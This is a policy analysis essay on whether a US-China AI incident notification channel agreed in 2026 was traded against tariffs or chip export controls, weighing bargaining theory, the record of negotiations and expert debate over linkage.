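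B can delay agreement instead of threatening to refuse forever, which would be hard to believe. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, models linkage on the assumption that the existing situation continues when talks fail. Without an AI channel, the two governments would continue to rely on embassies and telephone calls between ministers, which are tolerable as long as nothing goes wrong. Until then, delay does little harm to either government, so a government can plausibly hold out for months over a channel it intends to accept.

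A reputation for linking issues makes the threat more convincing. President Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Other officials have since said that US policy on Taiwan is unchanged, but in September a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion. Chinese negotiators who have watched this would find it plausible that Washington might demand something in return for an alert line.

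Repeated dealings have a similar effect. The two governments have a trade truce to renew by 10 January 2027 and a tariff deal to finish. If B opens the channel for nothing, A may expect the next favour for nothing too. B might therefore give up a gain of 2 now to protect its bargaining position in larger negotiations later. A might likewise refuse to make even a small concession, for fear of having to make another at every later stage of work on the channel.

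Domestic politics can commit a leader to a bargaining position even when the channel's own value does not. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, Martin studied how a country that imposes sanctions uses threats and side payments to get other countries to join. She found that success depends on whether the other countries believe the leading country, and that they believe it more readily when backing down in front of its audience would do it serious harm. A leader who has promised voters that China will get nothing for free would face that kind of harm. The lecture outline *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* lists related devices, such as delegating the decision to someone else or deliberately making it harder to retreat.

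But domestic constraints also weaken promises. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, Trump had less room to deliver what he had promised, according to Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. She added that Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk to. On that view, China should discount any American offer of chips in exchange for a channel. If the exchange is made in stages, the side that moves first may also get nothing in return, since Washington can revoke a licence and Beijing can stop answering messages.

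Leaders who control the agenda can keep issues apart as well as link them. In Musgrave's main case, President Richard Nixon got Japan to limit textile exports by linking the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. The textile industry made the same complaint about Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, and Nixon had similar leverage there, but he resisted pressure to link trade with security. Musgrave concludes that a president's autonomy may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. Japan and Taiwan depended on American protection, so their textile disputes offer little evidence of whether Washington could impose linkage on Beijing. But they do suggest that a president who wanted to keep the AI channel out of a trade deal could resist domestic demands to include it.

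Finally, a government may sincerely think the channel harmful, perhaps because its officials fear that alerts would give away too many secrets. A can then try to redesign the channel instead of offering a concession. If the two sides agree to leave technical details out of a first message, and this raises B's value from −2 to 2, B no longer needs compensation to take part. Even if B still bargains for an equal share of the gains, the concession falls from 6 to 4.

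### Why suspension looks cheap

Once the channel is working, the incentives change because both sides already benefit from it and either can threaten to suspend it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month of an incident in which the channel would save the suspending government 50 units, perhaps by preventing a mistaken retaliation. By suspending the channel for a month, that government loses 0.02 × 50, or 1 unit, on average. If officials expect the suspension to win even a modest tariff concession, worth 2 or 3 units, it appears worthwhile.

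The average comes from rare but large losses. In 98 months out of 100 the suspending government loses nothing, and in the other two it loses 50. A six-month suspension has about an 89% chance of passing without such an incident, and a full year has a 78% chance. The officials who ordered it can therefore usually report that they stood firm and nothing bad happened. They may conclude that the channel was never worth much, even though a 2% monthly risk would usually produce the same result. A minister can also announce a suspension the afternoon it is decided, but nobody can point to a crisis that a working line prevented.

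This calculation assumes that the risk and the amount the channel would save are the same every month. The risk is unlikely to stay constant, because governments suspend channels during quarrels, when each is more likely to interpret an accident as an attack. The channel could also save more in a tense month. If it would save 200 units instead of 50, the expected loss from a month's suspension is 4 units, even at the same 2% risk. A government that based its estimate on quiet months would have underestimated the loss by three-quarters.

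The other omission is the effect on the opponent. A suspension puts pressure on the other government only if that government minds the loss, and both governments may mind it equally. If each loses 1 unit a month, neither has an obvious reason to give in first. The suspension may then serve mainly to show anger, as it did when Beijing cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

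China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, is more optimistic. Andrade argues that trade pressure requires one side to depend on the other more than the other depends on it. Neither government benefits from a catastrophic AI failure on the other's soil, so in his view their shared vulnerability makes a notification channel "self-enforcing". This gives both governments a good reason to want the channel over several years, but it is a less reliable safeguard in any particular month, when the expected loss from cutting the line is small and a trade dispute is in the news.

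### When linkage makes agreement possible

The best argument for linkage is in the last row of the bargaining table. A gains 10 from the channel and B loses 2, so B will refuse a deal on the channel alone. If A adds a concession of 6, both come out ahead by 4. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that some scholars make the same point about international crises, where bringing in another issue can create a settlement that both sides prefer to conflict. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined US farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union and argued that linkage also counteracts domestic obstacles to opening markets by broadening the stakes.

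The most direct statistical evidence comes from military alliances. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared successful and failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of agreement. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points, or at most 23 after allowing for offers that historians may have failed to record. However, Poast counted only 20 offers of trade or aid in 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945. He also found that such offers reduced the chance of success before 1860, when trade agreements were less attractive, though this finding is based on very few cases.

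A government may well want compensation for joining an alliance, which can oblige it to go to war. An alert line requires much less: some secure equipment, a few trained people on duty at all hours, and a willingness to share information, which each government can limit. Unless one government thinks the messages would do serious damage, each probably sees a net benefit in the channel, and the two could agree to it without trade concessions. Linking the channel to trade would then affect how they divide the gains and add the risk that the talks fail over the concessions. The case for linkage would be stronger if they were negotiating laboratory inspections or limits on computing power, which could leave one of them worse off.

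Linkage might still help keep the channel open once it is running. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* shows how connecting punishments across issues can support cooperation, because a government that cheats on one agreement stands to lose another. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* adds that this works best when the issues are substitutes, meaning that losing both agreements hurts more than the two separate losses combined. A trade truce and an AI alert line may well be substitutes in this sense, since a government needs the line most when relations are bad. In theory, linking them should make both governments more careful with the truce.

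If the truce breaks anyway, the channel could be lost with it. According to CNA, Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, and China replied in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. The two sides shelved both measures under the truce within weeks. If a working AI channel had been part of the same bargain, either government could have cut it during those weeks. Both would then have lost their means of explaining an AI accident while they were already retaliating against each other.

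## Whether the AI channel was traded in the talks of 2024 to 2026

If one government had made a trade concession to get the AI incident channel, the talks of 2024 to 2026 might show some sign of it. Three tests could reveal this: whether either side demanded a concession for the channel, whether either side gave one, and whether the arrangement survived a later trade dispute. No public account up to late November 2026 reports a demand or a concession. The third test has barely begun, because November's dispute was mild and there was no working channel to cut off.

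### Chip complaints in Geneva, May 2024

The United States sent technical specialists to Geneva, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans described the most serious shared risks. He says the Chinese government instead sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a similar mismatch and say the discussion veered into political and trade concerns.

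The Chinese foreign ministry's own readout supports the central point, reporting that the Chinese side objected firmly to US restrictions on China's AI sector. The delegation was somewhat broader than McGuire suggests, since it included officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, as well as diplomats.

The two accounts disagree about motive. McGuire thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and he uses Geneva to argue for tighter controls. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the drift to who attended, a more innocent explanation, because foreign policy officials tend to raise foreign policy grievances. Neither account says that the Chinese side made its cooperation on AI safety conditional on chips. On the first test, then, Geneva looks like a case of using safety talks to argue about trade.

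Later events support that reading. Six months later in Lima, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons, although Washington had not relaxed its chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already favoured the policy for its own reasons. Within weeks Biden tightened the controls further. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China responded in December 2024 by restricting exports of several critical minerals to the United States. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the Lima statement. But a statement needs no staff or equipment, and a government gains little by renouncing it for a month, so its survival is weak evidence that an alert line would also survive.

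The Geneva talks did not resume under Biden, and the reason is unclear. He left office in January 2025, and a tariff war took up much of that year. In May 2026, about seven months after concluding the trade truce, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. The San Francisco agreement that led to Geneva also came when relations were improving. AI talks between the two governments have so far begun only in calm periods. In this sense they depend on trade relations even if neither government sets a condition, and that dependence could delay a channel as much as an explicit condition would.

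### Who asked for the channel

The idea of an alert line came late. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He described an exchange of methods and did not mention emergencies. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest in talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly.

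In July, Paul Triolo suggested that the talks could produce a mechanism for managing crises. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. At most, they suggested a possible commitment to make contact between scheduled meetings if something urgent happened. Two months later, after the Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach became known, Bessent proposed the notification system in New York.

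Washington therefore asked for the incident channel, and CNA also attributes the proposal to Washington. According to McGuire, Beijing had long wanted a regular dialogue on AI safety. Each government seems to have particularly wanted one half of what the two leaders announced in September. If they traded anything, the simplest exchange would have been the channel for the dialogue, which would have kept the bargain within AI. No source reports such an exchange, but it fits the known preferences at least as well as a swap of the channel for tariff concessions.

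No report describes Beijing refusing the channel, let alone dropping a refusal after a concession. On the eve of the summit, the only decision known to be outstanding was Trump's. *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) reported on 21 September that, according to sources, he would decide whether to approve the hotline. He had agreed by 25 September. Those four days left little time to bargain over concessions, although officials could have been discussing the idea privately since May.

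### Bessent and He negotiate AI in the trade talks

Bessent proposed the channel during trade consultations. On Sunday 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for the economy, met him and Greer in New York to discuss economic issues and how far the two sides had carried out earlier deals. China Daily adds in a separate sentence that the teams also held dialogues on AI. China might have sent a different official. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour from the summer that Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, would attend the first AI meeting.

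Because the same talks covered trade and AI, Bessent could have offered a tariff cut in exchange for the AI channel, or He Lifeng could have asked for one, without bringing in another ministry.

However, the setting alone is poor evidence that they did so. Bessent and He already led the main working relationship between the two governments, and the countries' leaders were due to meet that week. Anyone who wanted a quick agreement on a new subject would have gone through these two officials. Even governments that wanted to keep AI apart from trade would have needed someone senior to settle it by Friday, and neither had an AI ministry.

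The trade track matters more for the channel's future. If Bessent and He set up the AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, as China's Commerce Ministry expects, a breakdown in trade talks would leave the AI talks without a host, even if neither side decided to suspend them. Officials would have no meeting at which to settle who answers the line and what an alert must contain, and outsiders could not tell this delay from a deliberate one.

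### What each side gave in September

China's Commerce Ministry listed the AI channel among many outcomes, alongside tariffs, coal, banking and flights, in its statement of 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The Business Times' *US says China to buy 10 million tonnes of coal* describes a similar American package.

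| Item | What the United States gives | What China gives | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade truce, extended from 10 November to 10 January | Holds back tariffs | Holds back mineral controls | In force |
| Tariff cuts | Lower tariffs on about $30 billion of Chinese goods | Lower tariffs on about $30 billion of US goods | No start date |
| Coal | Nothing specified | Imports of at least 10 million tonnes a year in 2027 and 2028 | Not yet due |
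| Financial services | Nothing specified | Consideration of applications from foreign firms, including American ones | No timetable published |
| AI incident channel | Agreement to set it up | Agreement to set it up | Not known to be working |

A government that made trade concessions to get the channel would probably have given more than it received on the trade items. The tariff cuts are equal in value, at $30 billion by both sides' count, although the lists cover 77 categories of Chinese goods and 1,619 of American goods, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *We Are Totally Energy Dominant*. Beijing made both the coal and banking commitments to Washington. Beijing therefore gave more on the trade items, the opposite of what we would expect if Washington had made concessions to get the channel it proposed.

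The coal pledge is also modest, since it would only restore most of the trade lost in the tariff dispute. China bought more than 12 million tonnes of US coal in 2024 and virtually stopped when the dispute began in early 2025, according to Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026). A tariff truce is reason enough for China to resume buying, with or without an AI channel.

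This check has weaknesses. Negotiators handling a dozen items seldom balance each one, and the two-month extension of the truce may have been worth more to one side than to the other. A concession in return could also have come earlier, or could still be due.

Demands within the trade talks have been easier to see. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. The analyst Guo Shan told CNA that before committing to further purchases, China wants Washington to cut tariffs on Chinese consumer goods. An outsider could describe that specific condition within a day of the meeting, but nobody has described a comparable one for the AI channel.

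Chips are the concession that people most often suspect. After the Washington summit, Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks had not covered the possible sale of a small quantity of high-quality American chips that need export licences, ABP Live reported. He called these chips the "crown jewels" of American technology. He had also said after the May summit that chip export controls did not come up (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

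If Greer's account is accurate, the two sides did not trade advanced chips for the channel in September. But he had a political reason to say so, because Congress would have attacked a deal that included chips. His statement also covers only the most advanced products and that round of talks, so it does not rule out a concession on tariffs, less advanced chips or how strictly officials would enforce existing rules.

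China is unlikely to agree to an alert line in exchange for more of the less advanced chips, though it might still want better ones. It is already turning away chips that its companies have American permission to buy. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, up to 75,000 units each. By July an American trade official said that very few had reached China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, according to Stan.

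### The chip rule of 16 November

The September agreement faced its first test on 16 November, seven weeks after the Washington summit, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers need a licence before selling these chips to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

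The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* explains that data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain approval. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

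Bessent supported the rule as well as the channel. The Commerce Department wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Six days earlier, in the New York speech that The Straits Times covered, he had said that the two countries would have to reconcile competition with responsible leadership. He evidently did not think an agreement to exchange AI alerts obliged Washington to leave chip controls unchanged.

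Beijing may have believed that Washington had promised restraint on chips. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the rule ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry said it departed from the consensus between the two leaders. These complaints are the nearest thing on record to a sign of such a promise. But neither ministry specified what had been promised, and Chinese officials could have been referring to the truce or to the leaders' general commitment to stable relations. Neither statement connected the understanding to AI safety or to the incident channel.

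The timing of the rule may also have a domestic explanation. If the administration was answering critics at home, it may have given little thought to whether the rule would help or hurt the AI talks.

China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not specify the countermeasures or threaten to hold up work on the channel.

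Two days after those statements the leaders met, and both still spoke of working together on AI. In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington had not published its own account when that article appeared, so the evidence for the American side comes from interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules for AI and would work together on them. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips.

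Neither leader appears to have changed chip policy in exchange for this goodwill. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump had suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, but only once they were no longer the most advanced. However, CNA cites American media reports that Trump postponed tougher chip limits before the trip, and he told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before arriving. He held back for the sake of the whole summit, on which farm purchases and tariffs also depended.

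### What followed the Shenzhen summit

Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November. That could have hurt American manufacturers, since China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. On 24 November the Commerce Ministry instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports.

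The concession was limited. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China kept its ban on exports to American military users. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing requirements remained and that the extension ran for only two months, roughly in line with the tariff deal. The extension came hours after Trump had helped Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, return to his post at Nvidia. Beijing may have been responding to that, or may already have planned to match the date of the truce.

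China did not use its minerals to punish Washington in November. That it also left the AI agreement alone therefore shows little about whether it treats AI separately from trade. Officials who wanted to preserve the truce had reason to avoid retaliating anywhere. A harder test would be whether staff on both sides kept working out the rules for AI alerts after Beijing cut off minerals or Washington raised tariffs.

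A new trade dispute between the US and China may be coming. On 25 November Washington announced plans for tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% rate for China. The next day He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, called for a return to dialogue and said China reserved the right to take "necessary measures", VOA reported. The US Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing would probably regard the bill as crossing a red line and had made clear that it was willing to retaliate in such cases.

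Work on the channel has meanwhile produced no public results. On 19 November Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* said the two sides should settle the details in the coming days, but a week later none had been announced. Guo Shan thought the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, with Washington divided. A delay for that reason would harm the channel even though no one had used it as leverage.

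### Whether a trade could have stayed hidden

Bessent and He negotiated in private, and each government chose what to publish. An American official who had made a concession for the channel would have good reason to keep quiet, given the mood in Congress. Chinese officials would have less reason to hide a concession they had won, although they might do so to protect an American president they find easier to deal with than his critics. The absence of any report of such an exchange is therefore some evidence that none took place, particularly after two months in which rival camps in Washington leaked freely about chips. It does not rule out a private understanding.

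Some possible concessions would also be hard to link to the AI channel. If Trump's delay of the arms package for Taiwan was a favour to Beijing, it could have been in return for the truce, farm purchases or the AI channel, or meant to help the relationship as a whole. Even the officials involved might disagree about the reason.

The licence requests under the new chip rule give Washington many more opportunities of this kind. Suppose the Commerce Department approves several in January and Beijing names an office to receive AI alerts the following week. Outsiders could not tell from the timing whether the two had been traded. Evidence that Beijing had earlier refused to name an office until the licences were approved would settle the question, as would a Chinese official saying so.

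The record is also very short, covering one pair of governments, one meeting in 2024 and about six months of talks in 2026, during most of which both sides wanted the truce to last. No report shows that either government has sent an alert, so neither has yet had the chance to withhold one. The evidence counts against the claim that the channel was traded for concessions on chips or tariffs in September, but it is a poor guide to how either government would treat a working line during a trade war.

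A meeting and two trade deadlines will soon provide more evidence. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. The truce lapses on 10 January, and the suspension of the minerals ban lapses on 27 January. If the two governments let either deadline pass without a renewal and still appoint people to run the AI channel, that would be the first strong sign that they can keep the channel apart from trade.

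## The dispute over putting chip export controls on the table

The argument over whether to offer China looser chip controls predates the AI incident channel. It began in early May 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering AI talks. Domino Theory described how specialists soon split over whether such talks called for tighter or looser controls. Most of them had in mind regular meetings between experts or a pact restricting what AI developers may do. An alert line like the incident channel requires far less of each government, so a good reason to loosen chip controls in exchange for a pact may not justify loosening them for an alert line.

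### Chips in return for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby used to support the controls. He told The Wire China that in January 2023 he had thought they could keep China away from the most advanced AI, but that by the spring of 2026 he believed they had failed, because China was only six months behind. He had also just spent eight days in China, where people raised AI safety with him unprompted, but he did not treat those 30 or so conversations as proof that Beijing wanted a deal. His translator had warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

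Under the pact Mallaby has in mind, both governments would review powerful models before release and stop developers from publishing the models' weights. Anyone who downloads these files can run the model and remove its safeguards. He worries mainly about criminals and terrorists, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model in the middle of a cyberattack. He would consider loosening the chip controls to get China's agreement, but he would not give them up unilaterally, and he thinks talks could start with them in place.

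Mallaby thinks the controls barely slow China. If he is right, they are easier for Washington to give up, but lifting them is also worth less to Beijing. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Beijing might still want them lifted, because Chinese companies complain of a shortage of computing power and, in Mallaby's view, China sees the controls as an act of aggression. But since Beijing has turned away the H200, it would probably hold out for better chips, which Congress would be least willing to let China buy.

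Chips already delivered would also stay in China if the pact collapsed. Chris McGuire debated Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026). He said Washington could in principle immediately shut off computing power that Chinese companies rent from American firms, whereas a halt to chip sales would take a few years to have its effect. If Washington made Mallaby's trade, renting out computing power would therefore be safer than selling chips. However, the chip rule of November 2026 restricted rentals.

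### What a pact and an alert line each require

| | Mallaby's safety pact | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Review powerful models before release and ban open weights | Run an office that sends and answers messages about incidents |
| What developers give up | Control over when and how they release models | Nothing, apart from having to report incidents |
| What it takes to check compliance | Evidence of what laboratories are building and releasing | The recipient's own logs, for incidents it has noticed |
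| What a government loses if the other cheats | Ground to a rival that kept going | A warning, or time wasted on a false reassurance |

The pact would require China to give up a great deal. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese developers publish almost all their models openly, which helps spread their technology at home and abroad. Mallaby himself calls a move to closed models a major change for China. Beijing could reasonably want compensation, as the bargaining model would predict.

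Besides conceding on chips, Washington would have to restrict American open models. It does not restrict them now, and its 2025 AI Action Plan encourages them. McGuire agrees with Mallaby that open models are dangerous, but he warned in their debate that limits on them could conflict with constitutional protection of free speech.

None of this applies to an alert line that only carries news of incidents, but the line could become more like a pact if negotiators kept adding to it. Paul Triolo's July proposal, for instance, called for the two governments to define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. A government asked to accept red lines could reasonably ask for something in return, so adding them would weaken the case for keeping chips out of the negotiation.

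### Tightening controls while talking

McGuire wants AI talks to deal only with safety while Washington closes every loophole in its chip controls. He sees three ways to make Beijing negotiate seriously. Washington could help China catch up and trust it to behave, wait for a frightening AI disaster, or widen the American lead. He favours widening the lead. He argues that if China's leaders feared a growing American lead in AI, they would accept limits on their own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. They would also be more likely to comply, because Washington could use its better AI to detect cheating and retaliate.

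This is not linkage in Stein's sense, at least at first, because Washington would tighten the controls whatever China did about safety and would not offer to relax them. Over several years the controls are harder to separate from safety, because one of their purposes would be to make China accept limits on AI. A Chinese official who read McGuire's article could fairly conclude that Washington meant to use chips to pressure China on safety.

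McGuire also does not say what would happen to the controls once China accepted limits. If they stayed, China would gain only a slightly more restrained American rival. If Washington relaxed them as a reward, it would be making Mallaby's trade a few years later, from a stronger position. McGuire says nobody could verify an agreement today, but he does not explain how better American models would solve that problem.

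In McGuire's Cold War history, however, the crisis line came out of a shared fright. Washington and Moscow agreed nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then signed both the Hotline Agreement and a partial test ban within nine months of it. He considers it too dangerous to wait for such a fright with AI, but a smaller one may be enough for an agreement that requires so little. Beijing agreed to the AI incident channel about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, long before the United States could have built the lead McGuire wants.

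In the debate with Mallaby, McGuire gave another example that supports an unconditional alert line. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. The two governments were rivals in almost everything else, but neither wanted a thief or a rogue officer to launch an attack. McGuire hoped for similar cooperation with China on AI and saw no need to supply China with advanced technology to secure it.

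### How much a lead of months is worth

McGuire estimated in May that China was eight months behind the United States, and thought that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. In their debate, Mallaby put the gap at three to six months. The gap is usually measured by how long Chinese models take to match the best American results, so estimates depend on which tests and models are compared.

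McGuire also says AI models double in capability every four months. If so, a lead of *m* months makes the leader's models 2^(*m*/4) times as capable as the follower's.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Mallaby's lower figure | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | Mallaby's upper figure | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 8 months | McGuire's estimate for May 2026 | 2 | 4 times |
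| 18 months | McGuire's lower figure with tighter controls | 4.5 | 23 times |
| 24 months | McGuire's upper figure with tighter controls | 6 | 64 times |

The calculation assumes that both countries' models keep improving at the same steady rate. McGuire does not define capability here, and a model with 64 times the score would not be 64 times as dangerous. Still, the table shows why he thinks a longer lead would change Beijing's position. Mallaby dismisses the present lead, arguing that a country a few months behind can make up the difference by putting AI to use faster. McGuire accepts that for a short gap but not for one of 18 to 24 months.

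Whether controls could produce such a gap is uncertain. McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms. He told Mallaby that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Despite this shortage, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the lead. They buy, rent or smuggle American chips, and they train their models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. McGuire concedes that distillation helps them more as American models improve, so cutting off chips would not be enough.

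By late summer the gap between Chinese and American AI models still looked narrow. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American systems.

The size of the US lead in AI could decide which country has more leverage in negotiating a pact, but it matters much less for an alert line. If an American AI agent hacked a Shanghai hospital, Chinese officials would need an explanation whether their laboratories were three months behind or 24.

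### Whether a longer lead leaves room for safety

Anthropic gave another reason for supporting tighter controls in a policy paper on 14 May. If Chinese models catch up, the company argues, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Liang and Hu (2026) report in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, a reply in a Chinese state newspaper, that the United States leads by 12 to 24 months in one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. Bessent made a similar point that week, doubting that the two governments would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

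A longer lead would give American companies time for safety work only if they chose to use it that way. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks the strongest pressure on these companies comes from one another. If she is right, they would still rush to beat each other even if every Chinese developer were two years behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. That interest affects how its argument sounds in Beijing, though it does not refute the argument.

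ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that Beijing regards Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the company's proposal for a conditional international pause in AI development as part of a long effort to build a "safety narrative". Tarun Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva, had become Anthropic's head of national security by the time he testified to the Senate (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Moves between government and industry are common in Washington, but this one makes it easier for Chinese officials to suspect that American safety proposals serve American companies.

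Triolo objected that Anthropic's paper did not explain how deeper safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial", and that portraying Chinese AI as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical discussions harder. Events that autumn fit only part of this warning. Beijing agreed to the channel in September despite the controls, and Xi still spoke of cooperation on AI after Washington tightened them in November. But Triolo was writing about technical work, and the two governments have yet to publish any technical work on the channel.

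### Exchanging information without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings instead of a negotiation. Government experts would compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither side would make its safety measures depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Sheehan calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

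Sheehan expects each government to act on safety for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Talks would help each do this better and see what the other was doing. He admits that some safety techniques also make models more powerful, and suggests weighing the two effects. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

He opposes trading chips for safety work because that work never ends, and he argues that a government doing it only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only a bargain, he says, the Americans should walk away. His worry about half-hearted work applies well to the AI incident channel. A government that opened its end only to get chips could staff an office, answer late and say almost nothing, while claiming to have kept its promise. Washington would then have given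 up something of value without getting the candour it needed.

Washington has less reason to walk away from a crisis hotline than from a programme of talks. Even if Chinese officials volunteered little, Washington could use the hotline to tell them about American AI accidents and ask them questions, which would be worth the modest cost of running it.

MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. They add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, since that is what export controls are for. They would let experts discuss how to secure open models but not press China to stop publishing them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to weaken its companies.

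Leaving open-source policy out of the talks makes them easier to hold, but it also postpones dealing with the danger that worries Mallaby most, which may be the larger risk. MacCarthy and Schonander had themselves cited evidence of that danger in May 2026, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. In a recent evaluation, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. An alert line could still carry a warning that someone had used an open model in an attack, as long as the warning did not become a demand that China change its policy.

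*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, also favours talking but warns against signing anything. It notes that Japan left the interwar naval treaties in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the agreed limits. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme while others complied. R Street expects cheating on an AI agreement to be at least as hard to detect, because officials cannot measure a model's abilities the way they measured battleship tonnage.

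These are good reasons to be wary of a pact. But a government that honestly reports its accidents gives up some information without having to stop building anything. R Street supports crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was set up by a signed agreement. Taken literally, its advice to sign nothing would rule out even a short document on who answers the line and what a message contains.

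### Access to American models

Access is contentious partly because a model that is useful for defence is also useful for attack. An organisation with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos can use it to repair software before an attacker gets in. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

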